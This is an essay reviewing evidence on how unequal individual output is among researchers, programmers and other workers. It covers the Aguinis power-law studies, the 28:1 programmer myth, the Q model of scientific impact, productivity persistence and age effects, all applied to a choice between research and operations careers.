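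Aguinis and colleagues tested when output becomes very unequal. They collected 229 data sets covering about 625,000 people, including researchers, actors, politicians, athletes, bank tellers and factory workers. They scored each data set on five conditions, fitted a power law to each data set, and checked whether higher scores went with heavier tails. In the table, a positive correlation means that the condition goes with a heavier tail.

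| Condition | What it means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Past output makes further output cheaper | 0.28 |
| Monopoly | One person's output comes at the expense of colleagues' | 0.31 |
| Autonomy | Workers decide how to do the job | 0.22 |
| Complexity | The job involves much analysis of information | 0.07 |
| Low ceiling | Time or physical limits cap output | −0.23 |

The figure for complexity is small enough to be due to chance, yet career advice often gives complexity as a reason to expect heavy tails. 80,000 Hours, summarising the same research, lists complex, autonomous work as one cause, alongside output that can spread without limit and winner-takes-all effects.

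A ceiling on output limits how far the top worker can exceed the mean. Among 219 call-centre workers, the busiest made 1.9 times the mean number of calls per hour, since there are only so many calls anyone can make. Revenue has no such limit, and the top worker by revenue brought in 4.6 times the mean.

All five correlations are modest. The largest accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how heavy the tails were. Multiplicity and monopoly are also strongly correlated with each other (0.79), so their effects are hard to separate. And 54 of the data sets are lists of authors in different academic fields, so they amount to fewer than 54 independent tests.

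The measure of tail heaviness, the exponent of the fitted power law, also has a problem. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The fastest of 46 grocery checkers worked at 1.6 times the mean rate, while the most prolific of 37,757 urology authors had 26 times the mean number of papers, yet both data sets have an exponent of exactly 3.50. Dozens of others do too, which suggests that the fitting program could not go above 3.50 for many of them. The urologists' larger extreme is partly due to their bigger sample, but the exponent still misses an important difference between the two groups. Daniel and Todd also say they doubt the statistical methods in this line of research.

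*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) later revised this explanation by comparing seven types of curve on 229 samples from the same kinds of work. For 75% of the samples, the best fit was a curve whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's. Joo and colleagues take this as a sign that some people steadily produce more per year than others, without needing feedback from past success or sudden windfalls. If so, a newcomer should judge herself by her usual pace and give little weight to one early hit. But several processes can produce similar curves, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of its cause. It also doesn't explain why some people are faster, which could be due to Shockley's hurdles.

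### Do citations exaggerate the differences?

The textbook example illustrates the main objection to measuring how much people differ by their citations or sales. 80,000 Hours accepts that winner-takes-all effects could make citations very unequal even if scientific ability were not. Paper counts can mislead as well. *Productivity of a Scientist* mentions laboratory technicians whose names are on a hundred or more papers, though colleagues rarely credit them with the ideas.

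But these counts can also make people look more alike than they are. A paper count gives a breakthrough and a minor note one point each. A citation count gives the same credit to a paper that another scientist's whole project relied on as to one she mentioned out of politeness. Neither count can fall below zero, so a researcher whose mistaken result wastes a year of other groups' work still adds to her total. Daniel and Todd note that most measures of performance have this limit, so there is little data on the harm that people's work does.

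They also ask whether research in a young field has to reach some threshold of quality to contribute anything. Where nobody has settled on the right questions or methods, as may be true of parts of AI safety, a researcher might have to be very good to reach it. Suppose one person writes ten papers and another writes twenty, and only two papers pass the threshold, both by the second person. Judged by paper count, she did twice as much as the first person, although she made the only contributions.

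A threshold would change the choice between the two jobs. The break-even ratio of 2 assumed that an average researcher produces an average amount of value. If most of the value comes from a few people above the threshold, the woman who expects to be in the middle of the field might produce almost none, and research would have to be far more than twice as important before she should choose it. If instead the counts mostly reflect attention, she would lose less by being an average researcher than the counts suggest, and the case for operations would be weaker.

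## How unequal is output in engineering, policy and operations work?

Scientists' records show how much the woman with two offers might lose by being average at research. Her gain from taking the other job would depend on how unequal output is there. Programming is a good place to start, because researchers have often timed programmers at work and some programmers are famously claimed to be ten times as productive as others.

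### Where the claim came from

The claim goes back to a 1960s experiment designed to test whether time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once through terminals, made debugging faster. Time-sharing was new and expensive, and most programmers still handed their work to a computer's operators and waited for the result. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) had twelve experienced programmers write two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. Each person debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every run.

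Programmers debugged faster at the terminal, but the differences between them got more attention. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1.

*Programmer Variability* (Dickey, 1981) re-examined the raw data, which the best-known version of the earlier paper had left out. The programmer who needed 170 hours had worked in machine language and waited two hours for each run, while the one who needed 6 had worked at a terminal in a higher-level language. When Dickey compared only the eight people who already knew the higher-level language and allowed for the other differences in their working conditions, the range was about 5 to 1. This was mostly because one programmer with three years' experience took five times as long as six of the other seven.

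By then the larger number had spread. A panellist had mentioned it at a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, trade magazines had repeated it, and textbook writers had used it as evidence that programmers differ by a factor of ten or more.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reworked the same data and got a higher figure than Dickey. He found a ratio of 14 to 1 among people debugging under the same conditions, and 9.5 to 1 after excluding those who used the low-level language. A tenfold gap between two of the twelve programmers is therefore just about defensible, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone gains by being good at the work.

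### Why best-to-worst ratios mislead

A larger group is more likely to include someone extremely fast or extremely slow. *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023) gives an example using a typical spread for programmers. The best of five people is about 4 times as productive as the worst, and the best of thirty is about 9 times as productive. With the same spread, the best of 500 would be around 20 times as productive as the worst.

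Personal fit is a person's output relative to the average, not to the worst. Suppose the output of eight programmers follows a log-normal curve and the best produces five times as much as the worst. The best would produce about 2.2 times (√5) as much as the median and 1.9 times as much as the mean. Dickey's ratio of 5 to 1 therefore corresponds to a personal fit of only about 2 for the best of the eight.

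Prechelt pooled the times of 614 people on 61 programming tasks and compared the typical person in the slower half of each group with the typical person in the faster half. The slower person usually took about twice as long. People in the slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as those in the fastest quarter. The gaps were larger for writing programs than for understanding or changing existing ones. Most of these people were students, and some finished early by handing in worse work, so the times don't fully measure how good they were.

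The software author Steve McConnell still defends the tenfold claim. In Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, he says that researchers have found differences that large between programmers with similar experience. This need not contradict Prechelt, since two programmers can differ tenfold even if the faster half is typically twice as fast as the slower half.

### Twenty-one timed tasks

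Jørgensen brought together four data sets in which programmers worked alone on the same tasks. He measured spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Programmers | Work | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 experienced professionals in Norway | 5 changes to a web system, 4 to 12 hours each | 0.40–0.53 |
| 494 people on a US course, mostly professionals | 10 exercises in the language C, 3 to 7 hours each | 0.51–0.84 |
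| 100 professionals in Eastern Europe | 5 short tasks, 8 to 40 minutes each | 0.15–0.73 |
| 16 professionals in Europe and Asia | 1 small web project, about 41 hours | 0.71 |

Earlier researchers had mostly compared the hours people took, whereas Jørgensen compared output per hour. The choice of measure affects who stands out. If three programmers take 5, 10 and 20 hours to do the same task, the slowest differs most from the middle one. But in 100 hours they would complete 20, 10 and 5 such tasks, so the fastest differs most. An employer who needs one task done should worry most about hiring someone slow. Someone choosing a career has a roughly fixed number of working hours, so output per hour is the better measure for them.

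The average coefficient of variation was 0.55. The more productive half of programmers produced 2.44 times as much as the other half. This ratio matches the average of Jørgensen's results only when the Eastern European programmers are excluded, and the average across all 21 tasks is 2.27. With either ratio, the top fifth would produce about 40% of the output, or about twice the mean per person, if everyone worked the same hours.

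These averages leave out people who failed. On the hardest of the short tasks, only 15 of the 100 programmers produced an acceptable solution, and those 15 worked at similar speeds, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15. If we count the other 85 as having produced nothing, the coefficient for all 100 is 2.4. That is too high for a real job, where many of the 85 would have had more time or asked a colleague for help. But on hard work, whether someone can do the job at all may matter more than how fast they do it.

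Jørgensen also looked for cumulative advantage, in which early leads grow. In the two data sets with enough people, he split the programmers into four groups by years of experience. If leads grow, the gaps between programmers should be widest in the most experienced group. He found no consistent increase in the gaps with experience, and more experienced programmers were slightly slower on average.

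This is good evidence that speed at set tasks does not compound. It is weaker evidence about careers, where a strong reputation may bring a programmer better projects and colleagues, because everyone in Jørgensen's data received the same task. The best programmers may also have stopped programming. William Nichols, who collected the data on the 494 programmers, suggests in the Changelog podcast interview *The 10x developer myth* that their employers had promoted them into management.

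### Good days and bad days

In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), Nichols analysed how long 494 programmers took to complete exercises in a course he had taught. On one exercise, the slowest person took 55 times as long as the fastest. But the same people were seldom the fastest or slowest each time. When he ranked everyone from 1 to 494 on each exercise, the average person's ranks spanned 249 places. All but 12 programmers beat the average time at least once.

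Nichols concluded that about half the variation in time came from differences between programmers and half from each programmer doing better on some exercises than on others. Jørgensen analysed the same people and put the second share at 37%. He got 36% for the Norwegian programmers, although his summary says about 30%. Their estimates probably differ because Nichols used hours and Jørgensen used the logarithm of output per hour. A day stuck on a bug adds a lot to the variation in hours but much less to the variation in logarithms.

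Ranks also make people look less consistent than they are. Half of the 494 people had total times within a factor of two of one another, so someone near the middle who took slightly longer than usual could fall behind dozens of others.

Good and bad days largely cancel out over a career, so personal fit should include only lasting differences. Jørgensen tried to remove the day-to-day variation by cutting the coefficient of variation by 36%, from 0.55 to 0.35. That cut is too large because the 36% is a share of the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Removing it lowers the standard deviation by only a fifth, which leaves a coefficient of about 0.44.

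He estimates that the lasting differences have a σ of 0.36 among the Norwegians and 0.47 among the 494 on the course. If output follows a log-normal curve, we can calculate from these estimates that the top 10% would produce 1.8 to 2.1 times the mean. The long-career physicists in the top 10% wrote 2.4 times the mean number of papers, but that figure includes luck.

Someone can learn a lot about her own speed from a few tasks. Jørgensen's estimates for the 494 imply that lasting differences account for 63% of the variance on one exercise and 89% in an average over five. A person who is twice as productive as the median on a single exercise should expect to be about 1.5 times as productive as the median in the long run. Nichols is more pessimistic and says ten exercises were barely enough, but he wanted to rank individuals precisely, which takes more data than a rough estimate of fit.

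### Twelve years at one company

Timed exercises may still miss how unequal programmers' output is at work. Jørgensen describes G. E. Bryan's analysis of company records on almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application over 12 years. The top 25% completed 77% of the tasks. The top programmer completed 8.3%, roughly 16 times the mean.

In a log-normal distribution, the top quarter completes 77% of the tasks only if σ is about 1.4, three times the lasting spread among the 494. But the number of tasks people complete also depends on how long they stay and what work they get, and not everyone worked on the application full time. If 25 of 100 equally fast programmers stayed for all 12 years and the other 75 stayed for about 14 months each, the 25 would complete 77% of the tasks, the same share as in Bryan's data.

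Jørgensen doesn't report how long Bryan's programmers stayed, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains. It would be a mistake to put 16 into the career formula, or to assume that everyone at the company was equally fast. Programmers clearly differ in speed even when they have the same task and an equal chance to do it.

### What timed tasks leave out

In all these experiments, someone else had decided what the programmers should build. Nichols even gave his students the algorithms. The tasks involved little or no design, negotiation with clients or coordination with colleagues, and few lasted more than a day or two. Jørgensen lists most of these limits himself.

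An engineer at an AI safety organisation may have to choose between building a tool for running experiments and fixing the one researchers already use. Suppose two engineers write equally good code at the same speed. One builds a tool that saves ten researchers a tenth of their time, which is worth about one extra researcher. The other builds a tool that nobody adopts. Measuring how fast they work would miss this difference in output.

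Some of the largest claims about programmers are about this kind of difference. A Google executive once said that a top engineer was worth 300 times an average one. Mark Guzdial points out in Communications of the ACM that this was a claim about value, not the amount of useful code, and that the extra value could come from knowing the business. Nichols also accepts that an exceptional programmer might solve problems that an ordinary one can't.

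The evidence conflicts on whether output is more unequal when the work is longer and less tightly specified. The 41-hour web project had one of the widest spreads in Jørgensen's data, even though he had chosen the programmers carefully, and he mentions a similar project that one person finished in under a week while others took weeks or months. But Prechelt found no sign that longer tasks produced larger gaps. His tasks were mostly short, so his finding doesn't settle the question for work that lasts months.

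A fit of about 2 is a reasonable estimate for an engineer in the top 10% who mainly does work that others have specified. An engineer who chooses what to build could have a much higher fit, or a much lower one if she chooses badly, but none of these studies measured that.

### Ordinary jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, combined studies of output in many occupations and found that output varied more between people in jobs that involved more information processing. The examples in the table come from Daniel and Todd.

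| Complexity of the job | Example | Coefficient of variation | Average output of the top 10% (mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mail carrier | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Medium | Cook | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| High | Physician | 0.48 | 1.8–2.0 |

The last column can be calculated from the coefficients if output in the simpler jobs follows a bell curve. For the most complex jobs, Hunter and colleagues rejected the bell curve because it would give some workers negative output. The lower figure for physicians is based on a bell curve anyway, and the higher one is based on a log-normal distribution.

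The top tenth in demanding jobs produce about twice the mean, much like programmers on timed tasks. These estimates describe applicants, and employers turn down many of the weaker ones, so the people they hire probably differ less in output.

Differences in output were considerably larger in sales than in other work. Fundraising resembles sales more than most operations work does, so its differences might be larger too.

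### Is the bell curve wrong?

Psychologists and management researchers have disagreed about whether performance in ordinary jobs follows a bell curve. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They argued that individual performance usually follows something closer to a power law, with a few stars far ahead of everyone else. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that large departures from a bell curve often result from how people measure performance.

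Basketball shows how both sides can be right. In a data set that Beck and his colleagues used, points per minute on court did not have a heavy tail. But total points can differ tenfold between equally good players. If two players each score one point every two minutes, and one plays 2,000 minutes in a season while the other plays 200, the first scores 1,000 points and the second scores 100.

For a career choice, the scoring rate is a better guide than the total if someone nearly as good would have played the extra minutes. If nobody else could have played them, the total is better.

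Neither side's statistics settle the dispute. Daniel and Todd point out that Beck and his colleagues tested the bell curve only against an exponential curve, because their software often failed to fit power laws, which have fatter tails. O'Boyle and Aguinis chose fields in which people compete for publications, awards, votes or wins, so their results are weak evidence about people who run payroll, recruit staff or write policy briefs.

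### Policy and operations

None of the studies described here measured the output of policy researchers, legislative staff or civil servants. The closest data is O'Boyle and Aguinis's on politicians. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, they measured politicians in ten countries by whether voters re-elected them. But a politician can win many elections without improving any laws, and the staff who draft the laws don't stand for election.

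Counting successes would be a poor way to fill that gap, because big policy successes are rare. If 100 equally able officials each had a 3% chance every year of getting an important rule adopted, after 30 years about 40 of them would have no success at all, while a few would have three or more. Anyone who compared their records would wrongly think that they differed enormously in ability. Real officials surely do differ, but separating skill from luck would require some measure of the quality of their work, or very many attempts.

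None of these studies measured operations managers either. The work ranges from routine administration, which probably resembles the simpler jobs in Hunter and colleagues' data, to running an organisation, which is more like the complex ones. A manager's output appears mostly in other people's work, so measuring it would require following the same team under different managers.

Suppose an average head of operations raises the output of a 40-person organisation by 10% and an excellent one raises it by 15%. The excellent one adds the equivalent of two more staff than the average one, but her fit, the ratio of her contribution to the average one's, is only 1.5. In a 400-person organisation, the difference would be 20 staff, but her fit would still be 1.5 because the average head's contribution would also be ten times as large. A larger team makes the role more important, but it doesn't make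 being excellent at it a stronger reason to choose it over research.

Until someone measures operations managers directly, the figures for complex jobs are the best available guess. If the woman with two offers would be in the top 10% at operations, her fit there would be about 1.8 to 2.0. The break-even ratio would be the same if she would match the mean in research. If she would be a median researcher, the ratio rises to 2.1–2.4 using the physicists' papers, or 2.6–2.9 using their citations.

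## How much of a researcher's record is lasting ability and how much is luck?

The highest of those ratios, 2.6 to 2.9, come from physicists' citations over their whole careers. Using them to choose a job assumes that a median physicist could have known from the start how far below the mean she would end up. But some of that gap was luck, and only lasting differences between researchers can guide the choice.

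Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate the two with a simple model:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a scientist's career. Luck is p, a random number that differs from paper to paper but has the same distribution for everybody. Sinatra and colleagues interpret p as the potential of the project a scientist chooses, and Q as her ability to make something of it. With equally promising projects, a scientist with a Q of 4 gets twice as many citations as one with a Q of 2.

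In the first model, which left out Q, scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. That model failed because some scientists' papers were consistently better cited than others'. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Qs of 1.5, 3.3 and 10.

### Fitting the model

The data cover the same 2,887 long-career physicists for whom Daniel and Todd calculated top shares, or 1.2% of the 236,884 physicists in the *Physical Review* records. Among the 2,887, Q, p and the number of papers each roughly followed a log-normal distribution. The table gives the fitted spreads and two comparisons based on Daniel and Todd's figures.

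| Quantity | σ | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median | Average of the top 10% (mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a single paper (p) | 0.96 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Number of papers | 0.57 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Personal factor (Q) | 0.46 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Citations over a career | 0.87 | 7.5 | 3.4 |

To estimate someone's Q, we average the logarithms of her papers' citations, subtract the average logarithm of p (0.92), and undo the logarithm:

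Q = exp(average of ln c − 0.92)

Suppose a physicist's five papers have 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 citations. The average logarithm is 2.26, so her Q is exp(1.34), or 3.8. If her best paper had 400 citations instead of 40, her average number of citations would be almost six times as high, but her Q would rise only to 6.0. In a career of 50 papers, the same tenfold increase for one paper would raise Q by 5%. A researcher therefore needs many well-cited papers to have a high Q.

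### One paper and a whole career

Taking logarithms turns the model into a sum, so the variances of luck and Q add. Luck contributes 0.93 and Q contributes 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers. If we pick one paper by a physicist at the 90th percentile of Q and one by the median physicist, the first will have more citations only about two times in three.

Luck averages out as a researcher publishes more papers. It adds a variance of 0.93/n to the average of n papers, while Q adds 0.21 regardless of n.

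| Papers in the average | Share of the variation that comes from Q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 92% |

In Jørgensen's data, lasting differences between programmers accounted for 63% of the variation in time on a single exercise. A physicist would need seven or eight papers to learn as much about her Q as a programmer learns about his speed from one exercise. The programmer also knows his time the same day, while the physicist has to wait ten years after publishing each paper to count its citations.

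Luck may matter less in other fields. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) fitted the Q model to 28 kinds of creative work, including 14 scientific fields, film directing and hip-hop. Luck accounted for 51% to 56% of the variation in single works. Theoretical computer science, at 52%, was among the scientific fields where luck mattered least. At that level, you could learn as much about a person from five papers as from twenty in the physics data.

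It isn't clear why the two estimates are so far apart. Part of the reason may be that physicists who all kept publishing for twenty years in the same family of journals differ less from one another than scientists in general do, which would make Q's share look smaller.

### Why careers differ more than Q does

The physicist at the 99th percentile of career citations has 7.5 times as many as the median physicist. The gap in Q, the measure of ability, is smaller, with the 99th percentile at 2.9 times the median. Most of the remaining gap in citations comes from the number of papers.

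We can rebuild the 7.5 from the fitted variances. If the number of papers were unrelated to Q, multiplying the two would raise the 99th percentile from 2.9 to 5.5 times the median. But people with a higher Q also tend to write more papers (the correlation between the logarithms is 0.34), which raises the ratio to 7.2. The luck that remains after a whole career adds only the last 0.3.

Daniel and Todd instead conclude from the same model that career citations vary mainly because of Q, since a higher Q improves every paper. But writing twice as many papers also doubles a scientist's expected citations, and the number of papers varies more between physicists than Q does.

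This affects how much the woman with two offers would lose by being a median researcher. The median physicist has 0.90 of the mean Q but 0.69 of the mean citations. If only Q lasts, and the number of papers depends on unforeseeable circumstances, her break-even ratio falls from 2.6–2.9 to 2.0–2.2. If some people reliably write more papers than others, the higher range is closer to the truth, provided that twice as many papers are worth twice as much.

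### Predicting later work from early papers

Sinatra and colleagues tested how well early papers predict a scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of her papers have at least h citations each. They took physicists who wrote at least 100 papers, estimated Q from each one's first 20, and used it to forecast her later h-index. After 40 papers, 71% of the physicists had an h-index within two standard deviations of the forecast. When the forecast used the first 50 papers and was checked after 70, 81% did.

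These results are less impressive than they sound. If the model's margins of error were right and errors followed a bell curve, about 95% of the physicists should have been within two standard deviations of the forecast. Based on 20 papers, the forecast missed nearly six times as often as the expected 5% or so. Sinatra and colleagues had also used half of the 40 papers to make the forecast. Daniel and Todd put the miss rate at about 40% when a forecast based on 20 papers covers a career of more than 70 papers.

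The h-index also makes prediction look easier than it is, because it can never fall. Suppose two researchers have h-indices of 10 and 20, and each gains 5 over the next five years. Their old scores predict the order of their new ones perfectly, although their gains are identical.

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, found that an earlier formula for predicting the h-index was accurate partly because it mixed people of different career ages. It did much worse when they tested it on people at the same stage, especially those in their first few years. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that such a formula also lost most of its power when researchers used it to predict the increase in the h-index instead of the total, and describes predictions for early-career researchers as almost completely unreliable.

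A fairer test compares a scientist's early papers with the citations to her later ones. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013) did this for three separate career periods. The middle period predicted the late one slightly better than the early period predicted the middle one. No measure of early success was clearly the best predictor.

Prizes give some support to Q, since they don't depend directly on the formula. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index or number of papers. Q was also the best of these measures when Sinatra and colleagues calculated it from early papers alone. Daniel and Todd note, however, that it did much better with 15 years of papers than with six. Ranking by number of papers was barely better than chance. Because of the ten-year wait for citations, a Q based on someone's first six years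 of papers is available only after sixteen years.

More recent records are useful over shorter periods. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) selected researchers who had the equivalent of more than four papers in the most-cited 10% of their field in 2025. The typical researcher in this group had about two such papers in 2022, which is still an excellent record but about half of what their 2025 output would suggest.

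### Is Q ability?

The sample leaves out almost everyone who quit. Sinatra and colleagues say their findings hold in six other disciplines and under looser criteria, but they acknowledge that their data lack young scientists who left after a few papers. People whose first ten papers were better cited tended to have slightly longer careers, so Q probably spans a wider range among newcomers than among survivors. A newcomer also can't know whether she will be a survivor. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* therefore treats results for established scientists as an upper bound on how predictable careers are.

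A more basic objection is that Q may have nothing to do with talent. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally able scientists who each published 25 papers. The first citations went to papers at random. After that, the scientists mostly copied one another's references, and they were more likely to copy a reference to someone who already had many citations. The remaining 10% of citations were to the scientists' own work.

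Simkin simulated citations for equally talented scientists. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations had gone to papers regardless of who wrote them, this would have happened in only 0.2% of cases. The Q model also fitted the simulated citations better than a model of pure chance did, so a good fit is weak evidence that Q measures talent.

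Researchers probably do copy references. Simkin describes a made-up paper that a publisher used to show authors how to format references. It got about 400 citations, apparently because people forgot to delete it.

One reply is that Simkin's simulated scientists publish all their papers at once, so the simulation can't test whether people keep doing well with new papers. Real scientists mostly do. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than expected from shuffling the order of their papers. But this test could miss moderate changes, because with 25 papers in each half, chance alone can make the two estimates differ by a factor of up to 1.7. A stable Q could also reflect a lasting reputation gained early by luck.

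*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that Q describes differences between scientists but argues that a constant Q misses changes within a career.

Another reply comes from Simkin's own evidence. Six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians. That is about 29 times as many as chance would produce, so citations must reflect something that mathematicians value. But the other 16 winners were not in that group, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

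Even if Q reflects lasting differences, they might not be differences in ability. Simkin argued in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that a high Q more likely shows a talent for marketing than for good work. Sinatra and colleagues point out that the mathematics would be the same if Q measured a scientist's education, institution or field. Suppose papers in one branch of physics get twice as many citations as papers in another. Everyone in the first branch then has twice the Q of an equally good colleague in the second. Doubling Q is enough to move a median physicist above the 90th percentile.

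Sinatra and colleagues found that their results held when they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, and that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q. So a single famous co-author doesn't explain a high Q, but a well-equipped laboratory still could.

### Staying at the top

If the number of papers a scientist publishes depended mostly on luck, the most productive scientists in one decade would often be ordinary in the next. Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, tested this on 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked each scientist against others in the same discipline at three career stages, giving more weight to papers in more prestigious journals, and counted how many moved between the top and bottom tenths.

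| Move | Early to middle career | Middle to late career |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the top 10% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Stayed in the bottom 10% | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Rose from the bottom 10% to the top 10% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Fell from the top 10% to the bottom 10% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

If rankings were random at each stage, every figure in the table would be 10%. Kwiek and Szymula summarise the extreme moves as 1% or less, though the rise from the bottom in mid-career was slightly more common. Most scientists who newly reached the top tenth in mid-career had already been close to it. About 84% of everyone in the top tenth at that stage had been in the top three tenths earlier.

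Of the researchers in the top tenth early on, 52% were still there in mid-career and nearly half had dropped out of it. About 5% of everyone else had moved into it. If rankings follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the two stages. The 80,000 Hours guide gives a figure of 0.42 for structured interviews, so a decade of someone's work is much better evidence than an interview.

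These figures probably overstate how secure an early lead is. The data include only scientists who were still publishing after 25 years, so a top scientist who left after ten doesn't count as having lost the lead. Kwiek and Szymula say about half of all scientists stop publishing within a decade. They also gave every co-author full credit for a paper, which helps people who run large groups stay in the top tenth.

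Kwiek and Roszka (2023), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, found similar percentages among 2,326 Polish full professors. At each promotion, about half of the most productive 20% stayed in that group, but chance alone would have kept a fifth of them there. The Polish result therefore shows less persistence than the international one, even though both are about half.

### Ability or accumulated advantage?

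Kwiek and Roszka discuss two main explanations for why the same people stay productive. The "sacred spark" theory is that some scientists have more ability and drive. The other, cumulative advantage, is that early success makes later success easier.

Ability and luck both predict that most people at the top will stay there. Imagine 100 scientists who differ in ability but have equal resources. The ten best will usually publish the most in every decade. Now imagine 100 equally able scientists, ten of whom win large laboratories in a lottery and keep them for life. Those ten will also publish the most every decade. Someone who saw only the rankings could not tell the two groups apart.

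One way to separate ability from luck is to measure ability before people start their research careers. Daniel and Todd describe a study by Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) that followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Each extra point on the 42-point contest was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, a ten-point lead means about 55% more citations. The relationship was almost as strong among people who had competed in the same year and earned doctorates from the same university. This is good evidence that ability matters in mathematics, though some of the teenagers had better teachers than others, and a high score may itself have brought opportunities.

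The opposite approach is to compare people of nearly equal ability when only some of them succeed. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt did this in 2018 with scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. They found that the narrow winners went on to collect more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers (cited in Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*). The two groups were almost equally good, so most of that gap must have come from winning. The gap in useful research may have been smaller than the gap in funding.

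Ibrahim and Zaki tried a third approach with open-source programmers. They measured the impact of each project by how many other software packages came to depend on it. If a programmer has a lasting advantage, her first and tenth projects should resemble each other in impact about as much as her first and second do. If one success only helps the next few projects, the resemblance should fade. They therefore fitted this curve to the correlation between projects k places apart:

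r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

A represents lasting differences and stays constant as k grows, while Bρᵏ represents momentum and shrinks because ρ is less than 1. In their main analysis, A was about 0.25, so lasting differences explained about a quarter of the variation in impact. They attribute only about a fifth of the resemblance between projects to lasting differences and the rest to momentum.

That fifth is probably too low. It divides A by A + B, the value of the curve at a distance of zero, which is about 1.3 even though no correlation can exceed 1. The lasting share must be larger between neighbouring projects, where momentum has already begun to fade. The estimate also depends heavily on the figures used to fill a gap in the data between 2020 and 2022. Without them, the lasting share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other.

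Ibrahim and Zaki found no detectable change in the lasting part of a researcher's record after the release of ChatGPT, but their data end in September 2025 and could not have shown a moderate shift. They also caution that the lasting part includes visibility and position as well as skill.

This distinction matters to the woman with two offers because an advantage that comes with a job goes to whoever takes it. Suppose researchers at the laboratory that wants to hire her produce 1.5 times as much as equally able researchers elsewhere because they have better equipment and colleagues. If she is about as able as the other candidates, her personal fit there is still 1. The extra output makes the job more important, but it isn't evidence that she is especially good at research. If she has already worked somewhere similar, her publication record will overstate her ability for the same reason. She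 also has only a few papers, so her record is weak evidence of how much she will produce in the future.

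## At what age and career stage do researchers do their most important work?

A newcomer with a few ordinary papers may be a mediocre researcher, or she may not have reached her best years yet. People disagree about when those years come, partly because they define them differently. They may mean the years when a researcher produces the most work, when she produces her single best work, or when her work is best on average.

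The answers differ even for one imaginary scientist:

| Age | Papers | Average citations per paper | Chance that her best paper comes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 8 | 20 | 10% |
| 30s | 32 | 20 | 40% |
| 40s | 24 | 20 | 30% |
| 50s | 16 | 20 | 20% |

A researcher who publishes most in her thirties is more likely to write her best paper then than in any other decade. But a paper she writes at 55 is as good on average as one she wrote at 35. Someone who looked only at the date of her best paper might wrongly conclude that her work got worse after 40.

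### Lehman's and Simonton's curves

The psychologist Harvey Lehman gave the classic account of age and output in 1953. According to *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro, 2023), he found that the output of scientists, composers, artists and writers rose quickly early in their careers and then slowly declined.

Another psychologist, Dean Simonton, later gave the curve a formula:

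output in year t = c × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

Here t is career age (the number of years since the career began), a is the rate at which someone turns creative potential into rough ideas, b is the rate at which she turns those ideas into finished work, and c sets the overall level. With Simonton's typical values of 0.04 for a and 0.05 for b, output peaks after about 22 years. Someone who starts at 20 would peak at 42, and someone who starts at 35 would peak at 57, because the formula depends on career age.

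### Nobel laureates are getting older

Great discoveries may follow a different pattern from total output. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) determined how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work.

| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
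| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Before 1905, about a fifth of the laureates had done their prize-winning work before they turned 30, but by the end of the 20th century almost none had.

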